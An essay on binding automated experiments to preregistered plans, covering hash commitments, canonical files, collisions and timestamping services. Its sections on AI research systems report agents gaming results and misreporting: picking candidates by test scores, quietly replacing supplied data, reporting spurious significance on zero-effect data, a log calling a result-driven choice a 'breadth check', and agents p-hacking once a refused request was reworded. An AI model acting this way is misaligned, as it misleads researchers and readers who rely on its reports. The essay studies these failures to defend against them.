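# Hash commitments, frozen analysis code and blind analysis as ways to bind automated experiments to their plans

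## Why a preregistration needs more than trust

Preregistration is the practice of recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers adopted it early. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). Researchers in psychology and the other behavioural sciences adopted it later, mostly through OSF Registries and AsPredicted, two online services that store and date plans.

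Preregistration is a remedy for p-hacking, which means trying several analyses or configurations and reporting the one that gives the desired result. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less, so a single test of a nonexistent effect still gives a significant result one time in twenty. An analyst who runs k independent tests of this kind and reports the best one gets a significant result with probability 1 − 0.95^k, which is 26% for six tests and 64% for twenty.

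Much milder habits also do harm. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) considers an analyst who has two analyses to choose from and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value. If there is no effect, the analyst reports the first analysis half the time on average. Among the datasets where that happens, the share with a p-value of at most u is 2u − u², which is 9.75% for u = 0.05. This slight preference for the better-looking result nearly doubles the error rate, even though the reported test is correct taken by itself.

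Real cases tend to be less subtle. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, recall Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell, which became famous for reporting, for example, that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until it got a significant result. Journals retracted eighteen papers and Wansink resigned.

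A preregistration separates confirmatory analysis, which the researcher fixed before seeing the results, from exploratory analysis, which the researcher chose after looking at them. Many good hypotheses come from exploration, and there is nothing wrong with publishing exploratory results that are labeled as such. But reporting an exploratory result with a p-value is misleading, because the p-value can be taken at face value only for a confirmatory test.

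A registry can show that a document existed on a certain date, but readers have to take the researcher's word that they had not already run the study.

### When a rerun costs cents

Readers could rely more on trust when a study required recruiting people, because running it in secret first was expensive. Vaccaro compares kinds of research by how much time and money each additional configuration takes and how many defensible choices the researcher has. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but recruitment, payment and ethics review make each new version slow and expensive. Machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but a fixed test set and a standard metric leave less to adjust. Experiments on AI agents are cheap to rerun and also leave many choices open. The researcher can vary the model, the wording of the prompt, the sampling temperature (how random the answers are), the rule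 for retrying refusals and the way a script parses the answers, and each additional configuration takes seconds and costs cents. The comparison is qualitative, but it seems right.

Readers also can't see this search in the published work. A paper can report one model without mentioning the others its author tried, and a published prompt doesn't show the dozens of drafts that came before it.

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much room this leaves. It tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to be pulled towards a number they have just seen. For example, people who have just heard "5,000 kilometres" tend to guess that a river is longer than people who have heard "500" do. Vaccaro combined nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions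 and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 specifications, each of which a researcher could defend. For each one, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, where zero means no pull. Studies of people typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 values ranged from strongly negative, meaning that the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

Some of that spread is presumably real, since the nine models may differ in how strongly they anchor and the five questions in how much anchoring they produce. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor. But the selection problem is the same whatever causes the spread. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that happen to anchor as people do and present them as a robustness check, and a reader couldn't tell that they had been chosen for their results.

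Ordinary data analysis has the same problem once a script does the searching. The documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software package that measures what such searches can produce, describes an artificial dataset with a treatment effect of exactly zero and 25,920 specifications that a referee might accept. The package runs them all in about twelve seconds, and 1,268 (4.9%) come out significant, close to what chance predicts. Any one of these could go into a paper. A much shorter search also often succeeds. One procedure starts from the honest specification, changes one choice at a time to bring the result closer to significance, and stops at the first significant result. It found one on 64% of null datasets, after about 25 tries.

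Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated people, argued in 2023 that low cost makes preregistration less useful. Preregistration works, they said, because experiments are expensive, and they could see little benefit for one that costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro replies that preregistration has to supply the friction that cost no longer does. Vaccaro is right about the need, but a dated document alone supplies very little friction. Thomas and colleagues explain that preregistration protects a study only if the data do not yet exist when the researcher commits, and a released language model can be queried at any time. The researcher can run the experiment forty times and then register the version that worked. Horton's objection is therefore strong against preregistration taken on trust, but much weaker against a plan whose timing and history outsiders can check.

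### What AI research systems do with the freedom

AI agents already do a fair share of this work. In a February and March 2026 survey by Lyttelton and colleagues, cited by Gunsilius and colleagues, 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents, which are language models that read files and write and run code by themselves. The agents are also competent. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks in reproducing results from 54 papers, and Codex completed 62.1%.

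In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source systems that carry a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, p-hack. They invented a classification task that no model could have seen in training, and took from each project five candidate studies, clearly ranked from best to worst. Then they swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, and let each system choose which candidate to take forward. A sound procedure would ignore the swap, because a test set is meant for a final check, not for choosing between candidates. Across 200 trials per condition, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, compared with 0% when the test scores were the true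 ones. For Agent Laboratory, the figures were 10% and 1%.

This was benchmark research, which Vaccaro considers better protected. Luo and colleagues found no peeking at test data during training and no deliberate choice of favorable metrics. The bias came from the systems' design, which let the component that ranks candidates see the test scores. They also found runs in which a system had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made itself. Some of these runs reported 100% accuracy on a task where deliberate label errors capped accuracy at 70 or 80%, and the finished papers did not always mention the substitution.

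Both systems ran on models that are now well out of date, so the percentages are out of date too. The finding about detection is probably less dated. Luo and colleagues gave a language model the finished papers and asked it to spot four kinds of fault, in sets where half the projects had the fault. It was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, though it still flagged 30% of the sound projects.

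Asher and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to p-hack. According to the *p-hacking-skills* documentation, they ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused a plain request for significant results and called it misconduct. Andrew Hall, a co-author, said in a talk reported by Stanford GSB that the agents "had the nerve to scold us". But both agents complied when the same request was worded differently, so a method should not rely on such refusals as a safeguard.

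The newest evidence comes from Gunsilius and colleagues, who asked for nothing improper. They simulated a randomised trial of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured at two dates, and set every effect of the programme to zero. The agent received the data, a description of the design and a request for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The instructions even told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. A well-behaved test would come out significant on 5% of such datasets. The agents reported a significant result far more often:

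| Agent | Share of zero-effect datasets with a reported p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Picking the best of eighteen unrelated outcomes would produce a significant result about 60% of the time, and correlated outcomes would do so less often. Opus 5.5 could have reached its figure by choosing among outcomes alone, but Luna must have also searched through subgroups or regression specifications. The result also held beyond simulated data. When the team gave Luna data from three published economics experiments with a shuffled or invented treatment, Luna reported significance on 97% of 102 datasets.

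Behaviour varies with the task. Asked for the most statistically compelling finding in data from a classic study of minimum wages, Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest p-value because that "would overstate the evidence". By its own account it had looked at about thirty results, and its choices showed no measurable bias.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose correcting the p-value after the fact. They rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data, measure how much more often it picks its analysis when that analysis looks good, and raise the p-value accordingly. This lowered Luna's false positive rate to 5.1% but also reduced statistical power. When the team planted a true effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, a test fixed in advance detected it 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the corrected agent. The comparison slightly favors the fixed test, since its author knew which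 outcome to look at. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the analysis fully in advance would prevent the problem, but they object that it gives up the flexibility people want agents for. That objection is fair for exploration, but a confirmatory test doesn't need that flexibility.

### What a binding system has to establish

If outsiders can't rely on the researcher's word or the agent's good behavior, they need evidence to establish five things.

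1. The plan has not changed since the researcher recorded it.
2. The plan came before the data. For experiments on language models this may mean preregistering for a model that no company has yet released, as Thomas and colleagues propose.
3. Every run is accounted for. A researcher who registers twenty plans, or carries out one plan twenty times, and then shows a single success has kept to the letter of a preregistration.
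4. The analyst had not seen the result while still making choices. This is separate from the order of plan and data, because an analyst can file a plan in good time, peek, and then find reasons to amend it. Particle physicists deal with this by blind analysis, in which they hide the answer from themselves until the method is final.
5. The planned code is what ran, on the planned data. The systems that swapped in their own datasets failed here, whatever their plans contained.

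The basic tool for showing that a plan is unchanged is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" has a 64-character hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" has one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a researcher who publishes the hash of a plan cannot later present an altered plan that matches it. The hash does not settle the other four points. It can be computed just as easily for a plan written after the results, so it does not by itself show when the plan was written.

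A hash commitment makes a plan tamper-evident. The researcher can still change the plan, but anyone who recomputes the hash can detect the change. An enforced rule is one the system prevents anyone from breaking. For example, if a server withholds all outcome data until it receives the plan, the researcher cannot see the data first, and nobody has to investigate afterwards. Tamper-evidence is cheaper and needs less infrastructure, but it works only if somebody checks. Vaccaro doubts that people will, at least when checking means rerunning alternatives, because reviewers work to tight deadlines and the costs of reruns add up for other researchers.

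The safeguards a study needs depend on whether they must restrain a careless experimenter or a strategic one. A careless experimenter forgets what the plan said, reruns a crashed job and keeps the better output, or drops an awkward model for reasons that seem good at the time. This experimenter does not mean to deceive, and a record that makes the departure from the plan visible will usually lead to a correction. A strategic experimenter knows the checks and works around them, most simply by exploring first and then registering the pipeline that worked. In Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers disclose their pilot runs and attest that data collection has not begun. This helps careless researchers, but Vaccaro concedes that dishonest ones can still lie.

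AI agents are hard to place between the two. In another test by Gunsilius and colleagues, on survey data about immigration and support for the welfare state, Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and noted in its log that this was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then reported the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". In the replays, it chose that analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was favourable as it did overall. There is no sign in the log of a plan to deceive, but anyone who relied on Luna's description there would have been misled. Even where the agent is not strategic, the person instructing it may be, and can have it look for gaps in the checks as easily as it looks for significant results.

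## Committing to a hypothesis with a hash

The easiest way to commit to a plan is to publish it, but a researcher may have good reasons to wait. A competitor could run the study first, or participants could read what the researcher expects to find. If the study is about a language model with web access, the model could find the plan too. A commitment scheme addresses this in two phases. In the commit phase, the researcher publishes a short value that commits them to the text without revealing it. In the reveal phase, usually after the study, the researcher publishes the text, and anyone can check that it matches the value.

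Scientists made similar commitments long before computers. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv* and only later gave the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). Galileo also announced the phases of Venus in an anagram. Anagrams have two weaknesses that hash functions largely remove. The same letters may spell a different sentence, which leaves the author some room to change the answer, and a patient reader may unscramble them before the author reveals the solution.

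### The two phases

Let m be the plan and H a hash function such as SHA-256. The researcher also needs a nonce r, a random number used only for this commitment.

1. The researcher writes m and generates r, typically 256 random bits.
2. The researcher computes c = H(r || m), where || means that the two are joined end to end.
3. The researcher publishes c and keeps r and m private. This is the commitment.
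4. After the study, the researcher publishes r and m. This is the opening.
5. Anyone can now compute H(r || m) and compare it with c.

The scheme must be binding, meaning that the researcher cannot find a different pair, r′ and m′, that gives the same c. It must also be hiding, meaning that someone who sees only c learns nothing useful about m. No scheme can have both properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible r and m. That search would reveal the plan to a reader if only one plan fitted c, and would let the researcher choose among plans if several did. In practice, both properties of a SHA-256 commitment depend on such searches taking far too long to complete.

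The nonce also needs a fixed length. Otherwise a researcher whose plan began "No increase in accuracy" could later claim that the nonce ended with "No " and the plan began with "increase". The joined text would be the same, so the hash would be too.

Here is a short plan for an anchoring experiment like the one in Vaccaro's simulation. A real file would have the actual version name and hash in the last two lines.

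```
hypothesis: a high anchor raises the model's estimates
direction: increase
outcome: mean anchoring index over five questions
exclusions: replies that contain no number
stopping rule: 200 replies per condition, one run
threshold: p <= 0.01
model: the provider's dated version name
data: SHA-256 hash of the question file
```

The researcher puts 256 random bits, r, in front of this text, hashes the result and publishes the 64-character hash, c. Suppose the experiment then gives p = 0.03, so the hypothesis fails under the plan's threshold of 0.01. The researcher changes 0.01 to 0.05, a single character, and publishes the edited file along with r. A reader who hashes r and the edited file together gets a value that matches c in about four of its 64 characters, as two unrelated hashes would by chance, so the check fails.

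The mismatch does not show which line changed, but the reader now has r and can hash likely originals with it. Restoring 0.01 reproduces c, which proves what the researcher had committed to. A researcher who wants to hide a failed prediction does better to leave the commitment unopened.

Without the nonce, the commitment would be H(m), and a reader could guess its contents. A field with 50 common outcomes, 20 treatments, two directions and five usual thresholds would have 10,000 plausible hypotheses, and a laptop could hash them all in well under a second and look for c in the list. Anyone can recognise a one-character prediction on sight, because the hash of "1" always begins 6b86b273 and the hash of "0" always begins 5feceb66. With a 256-bit nonce, the reader would have to repeat the 10,000 guesses for each of about 10^77 possible values of r. The researcher needs a fresh nonce for each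 commitment, because opening a commitment reveals its nonce.

Recent papers often publish a plain hash instead. For example, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four preregistered studies of a language model and the software around it, gives a plain SHA-256 hash of a preregistration file. A plain hash is just as binding, and nobody is likely to guess a long document word for word. The risk of a correct guess is greater for short, machine-readable plans with a few standard fields, which are the natural format for automated experiments.

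### What the file has to contain

A commitment fixes only what is in the file. Each missing field leaves the researcher a choice to make after seeing the results:

| Field | What the researcher can still choose if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Which of several related claims the study was about |
| Direction | Whether a fall counts as support as much as a rise |
| Outcome | Which of several measures to report |
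| Exclusions | Which refusals, unreadable answers or outliers to drop |
| Stopping rule | When to stop collecting data, and whether to repeat a failed run |
| Decision threshold | Whether p = 0.03 is a success |
| Model identifier | Which version of the model to use |
| Data identifier | Which dataset, or which part of it, to analyse |

A researcher can commit to a vague plan with a hash and still be free to run almost any analysis. The hash of "we will test whether language models show anchoring" is as secure as any other, but all 2,430 of Vaccaro's specifications would satisfy that plan.

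A plan can specify an analysis very exactly. In *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, a study of language models that complete programs for computer-aided design (CAD), Xiao (2026) wrote the statistical test into the plan as a line of code, including how it treats pairs with no difference between conditions. The plan also said not to round p-values before comparing them with 0.05. Xiao later reran one of the tests with five ways of handling the zero differences and got p-values from 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. All were far below 0.05, so the choice did not matter there, but a fifty-fold range would matter for a result near the threshold.

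The stopping rule is easy to leave incomplete, because people tend to think about sample size and forget about crashes. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) reports that one condition for one test subject was attempted five times. Before the fifth attempt, the team logged a rule that another failure would make the result missing data, and they followed it when the attempt failed. This is much better than retrying until a run succeeds, but a rule written after four failures is weaker than one in the original plan.

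Identifying the model can be hard. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which tested neural networks trained on fluid flows, identified the saved models in its first study by the names of their training runs. For the two later studies, the team committed to the SHA-256 hash of every saved model before opening the test data. Unlike a name, a hash cannot later refer to a different file. But researchers who use a commercial model over the internet have no file to hash, and Vaccaro warns that such a model's behaviour may change even when its version name stays the same. Vaccaro recommends archiving all inputs and outputs, which at least preserves what the model produced. Technical settings can also change the output. Xiao found that processing the same prompts in batches of 8 and of 32 gave identical output only 78% of the time, and so fixed the batch size in advance.

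The researcher and the reader must also hash exactly the same bytes. Windows and Unix mark line ends differently, a text editor may add a blank line at the end, and a program may save the fields of a data file in a new order. Any of these differences changes the hash completely without changing the plan's meaning. An honest researcher may therefore fail the check, and someone who did change the plan can blame the failure on line endings. A canonical form prevents this by setting rules that allow only one byte sequence for each plan. For JSON, a common format for structured data, the rules fix the order of the fields, the spacing and how numbers are written. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) stores each frozen part of its plan as canonical JSON and lists the hashes of the parts in a protocol file, so the hash of that file covers every part.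 If no program has to regenerate the file being hashed, keeping the original and never saving it again is simpler.

A canonical form also has to specify where the hash goes. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put each preregistration's hash in the header of the same file. Adding the hash changes the file, so the hash will match only if the calculation skips or blanks the line containing it, and readers need to know that rule to check the hash.

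### Collisions and shortened hashes

Two different files with the same hash form a collision. A researcher who can make one could write one plan that predicts a rise and another that predicts a fall, publish their shared hash, and later reveal whichever plan turned out to be right. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the researcher chooses it.

MD5 and SHA-1 are therefore unsuitable for commitments. Researchers have been able to produce MD5 collisions since 2004, and a laptop can now do it in seconds. Cimpanu reports in *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* that SHA-1 was broken in theory in 2005 and in practice in 2017, and that researchers found a chosen-prefix attack in 2019. In a chosen-prefix attack, the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes an ending for each so that the hashes are equal. A dishonest researcher could use two opposite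 plans as the beginnings and make the endings look like stray data.

SHA-256 has resisted attack much better. It scrambles each block of input in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure their progress by how many steps they can attack. *Practical Collision on SHA-256* (Li, 2024) presented an actual collision for 31 steps. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the work for 36 steps to about 2^58 operations, which is within reach of a well-funded group. Its attack on 38 steps would take about 2^104 operations, tens of trillions of times as many as for 36. Its method gives no useful attack on 39 steps of SHA-256, which leaves a wide margin below the full 64.

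AI is speeding up this kind of research. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found an improved attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, a standard cipher. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) considers the attack no threat to the full cipher and thinks it is significant that Mythos found nothing stronger. For extra security, a researcher can publish a second hash made with SHA-3, which has a different design, so that a forger would need two files that collide under both. Collision attacks discovered later don't endanger old commitments, because a forger has to make the collision before committing. To change a plan after publishing its hash, the forger would have to find a second file that matches a fixed value, which is much harder, and nobody has a practical way to do it even for MD5.

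A more ordinary weakness is a shortened hash. Xiao prints only the first eight characters of each hash in the paper, with the full values in the released files. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion possibilities. A researcher could make 65,536 versions of each of two opposite plans, differing only in invisible spaces, and expect to find a pair whose hashes share those eight characters. Even matching a prefix already in print takes only about 4.3 billion tries, which one graphics card can manage within a minute. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of how language models cope with long tasks, lists sixteen characters. That rules out matching a printed prefix for most people, but finding a matching pair would still take only about 4.3 billion versions of each plan. There is no reason to suspect that this happened in either paper, but a commitment should give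 all 64 characters.

### Opening only the winner

The main weakness of commitments is that a researcher can commit to twenty plans, carry them all out, and open only the one that worked, without breaking the hash function. The opened plan passes every check. Anyone who finds the other nineteen commitments sees only random-looking characters. The hiding property, which protects honest researchers from competitors, also prevents readers from learning what those plans were.

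If there is no real effect, twenty independent tests still give at least one "success" 64% of the time. The same formula, 1 − 0.95^k, applies when a researcher repeats a whole study k times with new data. At Horton and colleagues' dollar and thirty seconds per experiment, a false discovery is cheap:

| Runs of the whole study | Chance of at least one false positive | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
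| 1 | 5% | $1 | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 23% | $5 | 2.5 minutes |
| 14 | 51% | $14 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 64% | $20 | 10 minutes |
| 59 | 95% | $59 | 30 minutes |

A stricter threshold gives limited protection because more runs can offset it. At p ≤ 0.005, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.5% in 20 runs but 50% in 139 runs, which cost $139 and take a little over an hour.

The published result also becomes much weaker evidence. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. A significant result from a single run is then sixteen times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. With twenty runs, at least one is almost certain to give a significant result if the effect is real, but there is a 64% chance of this even if it is not. The ratio falls from 16 to about 1.6, and a reader who sees only the successful plan cannot tell which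 ratio applies.

The formula assumes independent tests. Tests of similar hypotheses on the same data tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive. Opposite predictions raise it slightly. If one plan predicts a rise and another predicts a fall, each with a one-sided 5% test, the chance of a false positive is exactly 10%, because the two can never both succeed. Reruns of a study whose outputs vary at random are close to fully independent. One setup in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* became fully deterministic once the model was unloaded between runs. An exact rerun of such a setup repeats the old result, so a cheating researcher has to vary something, such as the prompt, to get a different one.

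Leaving a result out is not always misleading. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) compares two women. One tests a urine sample for pregnancy and for drugs and reports only that she is pregnant, which is true whatever the drug test showed. The other takes 100 pregnancy tests and reports only the single positive one. By this reasoning, an unopened commitment does no harm if it concerns an unrelated question. The paper also argues that openness about a study's methods and data is enough to expose the harmful kind of selection, without preregistration. This seems too optimistic for experiments that are easy to repeat, because a researcher can be fully open about the twentieth run and never mention the first nineteen. *Time to adjust* (2020), on selective reporting in psychology, more accurately observes that readers of a significant result can never know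 how many failed attempts came before it.

### Making the unopened plans visible

One remedy is to number commitments in public. If a researcher opens number 17, readers know to ask about the other sixteen. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* takes a similar approach, with eleven hashed preregistrations that readers can check one by one. But a researcher who keeps the list could leave out a twelfth. Even if a registry assigns the numbers, a researcher can start a second series under another name, so numbering helps little unless the registry checks who is behind each account.

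A second remedy is to require researchers to open every commitment by a set date, and to count any that stay closed as failures. Readers can then correct for the total number of commitments. With twenty commitments, each test would need p ≤ 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back down to 4.9%. Researchers who lose their nonce can't open their commitment, so it would count as a failure. The rule therefore works better if a registry holds the plan from the start. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* used this arrangement for two plans, which the registry OSF kept private until the paper came out.

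*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) mentions a stricter rule, suggested by a reviewer, under which researchers would have to report the results of one preregistered study before preregistering the next hypothesis. This would prevent anyone from holding twenty sealed plans at once, but it would also slow down honest work that needs several parallel tests. A researcher could still try things out in private before registering anything.

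The third remedy is to commit to a whole set of plans at once. The researcher declares the number of plans, n, commits to each, and publishes one root hash, R = H(n || c₁ || … || cₙ). Readers need all n commitments to check R, so they can see how many plans the researcher has not revealed. A Merkle tree, a branching arrangement of hashes, would let readers check one plan without seeing the rest, but the researcher could then hide how many plans remain unrevealed. The root hash works well against a researcher who drops plans from a declared set, but a determined cheat can instead publish twenty root hashes, each for a set of one plan.

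None of these remedies prevents a researcher from making one commitment, running that plan twenty times and reporting only the best run. Exposing this would require a complete record of runs that the researcher cannot edit. Commitments therefore restrain careless researchers much better than those who deliberately look for ways around them.

### The CAD study's four frozen protocols

In a CAD study, Xiao trained a small language model to complete design programs that begin with a header naming features of the part, such as a circular profile, and tested what happens when the header is wrong. Xiao fixed the rules in four protocols, arranged in two chains, and recorded each protocol's hash before running the evaluations it governed.

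The first chain covers an initial experiment and a control, a model trained with shuffled headers so that it could not learn any connection between a header and its program. Xiao froze the control protocol and its analysis script on 7 July 2026 and ran the evaluations the next day. The initial experiment was too small. It covered only 38 distinct programs, and the main effect for one of the two header formats was significant in just one of three training runs.

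The second chain covers a replication with 400 programs and a new test of the control. Xiao froze the replication protocol at 02:25 UTC on 6 August and launched the evaluation twelve minutes later. Models that received a wrong header produced 33% or 25% of the intended features, depending on the header's format, compared with 41% for a model that had never seen headers.

Several of the frozen rules were meant to prevent selective reporting. Xiao had to report both tests of the control together, regardless of which looked better. The protocol fixed the sample at 400. A larger sample was allowed only if a preliminary count showed too little usable data, and it had to be a separate experiment. The protocol also specified the wording of the conclusion for each possible outcome, including failure.

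The last freeze was only partly blind. When Xiao froze the plan for retesting the control, Xiao already knew the main model's scores on those 400 programs, but not the control's. Since the test compares the two, Xiao knew roughly how the control had to behave for the test to succeed. But the decision rules were copied word for word from the July protocol, apart from adjustments for the larger sample, so Xiao had little left to tune.

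The hashes proved useful against ordinary accidents. Xiao once launched the retest with a setting that would have added new output to frozen files, stopped it within three minutes, and confirmed that the files were unchanged. The frozen list of programs also included some hashes that went out of date when Xiao changed the code the next day, before the launch. Correcting the list would have changed its own hash, so Xiao left it alone and recorded the correct hashes in a separate file.

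Freezing the plan also preserved a mistake. The plan treated the 400 programs as independent, but many began identically, so the models received only 298 distinct inputs. When Xiao reanalysed the results by distinct input, the p-value for one of the six main comparisons rose from 0.011 to 0.098. The overall conclusion still met the frozen rule. Xiao now reports the stricter analysis as the main one, which is a visible deviation from the plan and weakens the claim.

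The twelve minutes between freeze and launch are harder for an outsider to confirm. Xiao cites the hashes and the dates in the project's repository, but a hash contains no date, and a researcher can set the date on a repository entry to anything. *What Does a Harness Repair?* has the same gap and acknowledges that the freeze time of its third study, 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, appears only in a private repository, with no independent timestamp.

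## Proving that the plan came before the data

Unlike the dates in Xiao's repository, a timestamp comes from an outside source. It shows that the plan existed by a certain time, but not that the data came later, because the researcher may have had the data by then.

To prove that the plan came before the data, readers need a latest possible date for the plan and an earliest possible date for the data. Timestamping services supply only the date for the plan.

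### Why a Git date is only the author's word

Many researchers keep their plans and code in Git, a program that records versions of files. Each recorded version, called a commit, includes a date. The date comes from the author's computer, and the author can set the clock back or tell Git which date to write.

Git partly protects the order of versions. Each commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, its date and the previous commit's identifier, so changing an old plan changes every later identifier. But outsiders can notice this only if they kept the old identifiers, and the author can rebuild the whole history with new dates in seconds. The documentation of *prereg*, a command-line tool for freezing research plans, warns that whoever holds a repository can rewrite its history. Uploading the repository to a public host such as GitHub helps a little, since the company can tell when the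 files arrived. The date readers see beside a commit still normally comes from the author's computer.

### Signed tokens

A timestamping authority is a service that signs statements of the form "this hash reached me at this time". Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the standard procedure, known as RFC 3161:

1. The researcher's software sends the authority a hash and the name of the hash function, usually with a random number that stops anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one.
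2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length for that function. It does not examine the hash any further, and it never sees the plan.
3. The authority adds the time, a serial number and a code for its own policy, and signs the result with a private key that it uses only for timestamps. This signed statement is the token.
4. The software checks the signature, the hash and the random number, and stores the token beside the plan.

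The exchange takes seconds, and anyone with the authority's public key can later check the token without contacting the authority. A token can also include the accuracy of its time. Two tokens from ordinary authorities prove which was issued first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. Xiao's twelve minutes would easily be enough.

Readers have to trust the authority to keep an accurate clock, protect its private key and not sign false dates. Adams and colleagues allow organisations to run an authority for internal use, but if a company timestamps its own evaluation plans on its own server, readers still have to trust the company about the date. The token also leaves out the requester's name by design, so a researcher can collect tokens for twenty plans and show only one.

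### When signing keys fall

Many authorities sign with RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. Anyone who factors the number in an authority's public key can work out its private key and then sign tokens with any date, even one decades in the past.

Short RSA keys have already been factored. McPherrin (2026), in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, searched old web browsers for weak keys, found a 512-bit one that Netscape had shipped in March 1999, and factored it on a desktop computer. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, with the help of Claude, and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The previous record, 862 bits, had stood for sixteen days.

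Keys of 1,024 bits, which were common when RFC 3161 came out, are the next at risk. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, have found more efficient ways both to factor these keys and to forge signatures. Another team did forge 1,024-bit signatures this year, using 1,380 core-years over five months. Schneier (2026) notes in *New Attack Against RSA* that this team's attack works only on signatures without padding, the standard formatting that software adds before signing. Timestamp tokens use padding, so the attack does not threaten them.

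According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, the usual minimum key length today is 2,048 bits, which ordinary computers still cannot break. A token issued now should be safe for as long as most readers will care about the plan, unless a large quantum computer arrives first. But once someone can forge a token dated 2005, a genuine token from 2005 proves nothing by itself. The owner can prevent this by getting a new token, signed with a stronger key, that covers both the plan and the old token, but must do so before the old key is broken. A journal that stored the token when the paper was submitted could also vouch for it.

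### Linked timestamps

In 1990 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a way to rely less on the authority. Their service joins each timestamp to the one before it. If h is the hash of the plan that arrives as number n, at time t, the service computes

Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁ || n || t || h)

and gives the researcher this value, called a link, with the details needed to check it. If the service later wanted to slip a backdated plan in between numbers 500 and 501, link 501 would change, and so would every link after it. From time to time the service prints its latest link in a newspaper, which fixes all the earlier ones. A company called Surety started selling timestamps of this kind in January 1995.

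There is no signing key to steal or factor. Readers have to trust the hash function and the surviving copies of the newspaper. They also have to trust the service a little, because it can recompute the unprinted part of the chain until the next link appears in print. With weekly printing, a dishonest service could backdate a plan by several days, and would risk exposure only if a customer complained that their link had changed. Several days would hardly matter for a three-year clinical trial, but a researcher can run a language-model experiment hundreds of times in a week.

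### OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps, a free system that Peter Todd started, uses Bitcoin in place of the newspaper. Bitcoin's record of payments is a chain of blocks, each containing the hash of the one before, and thousands of computers keep copies of it. The researcher's software sends a hash to several public servers called calendars. Each calendar combines the hashes it receives into a single hash and pays to include it in a Bitcoin transaction. The researcher gets back a proof file listing the steps that lead from the plan to the block. A reader repeats the steps and compares the result with a copy of the block.

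Readers don't need to trust the calendars, because the worst a calendar can do is fail to timestamp the plan. To backdate a plan, someone would have to rebuild an old block and every block since, which would take more computing power than the rest of the network combined. However, the times are only approximate, because the computer that creates a block also sets its time, and the network accepts times up to two hours ahead.

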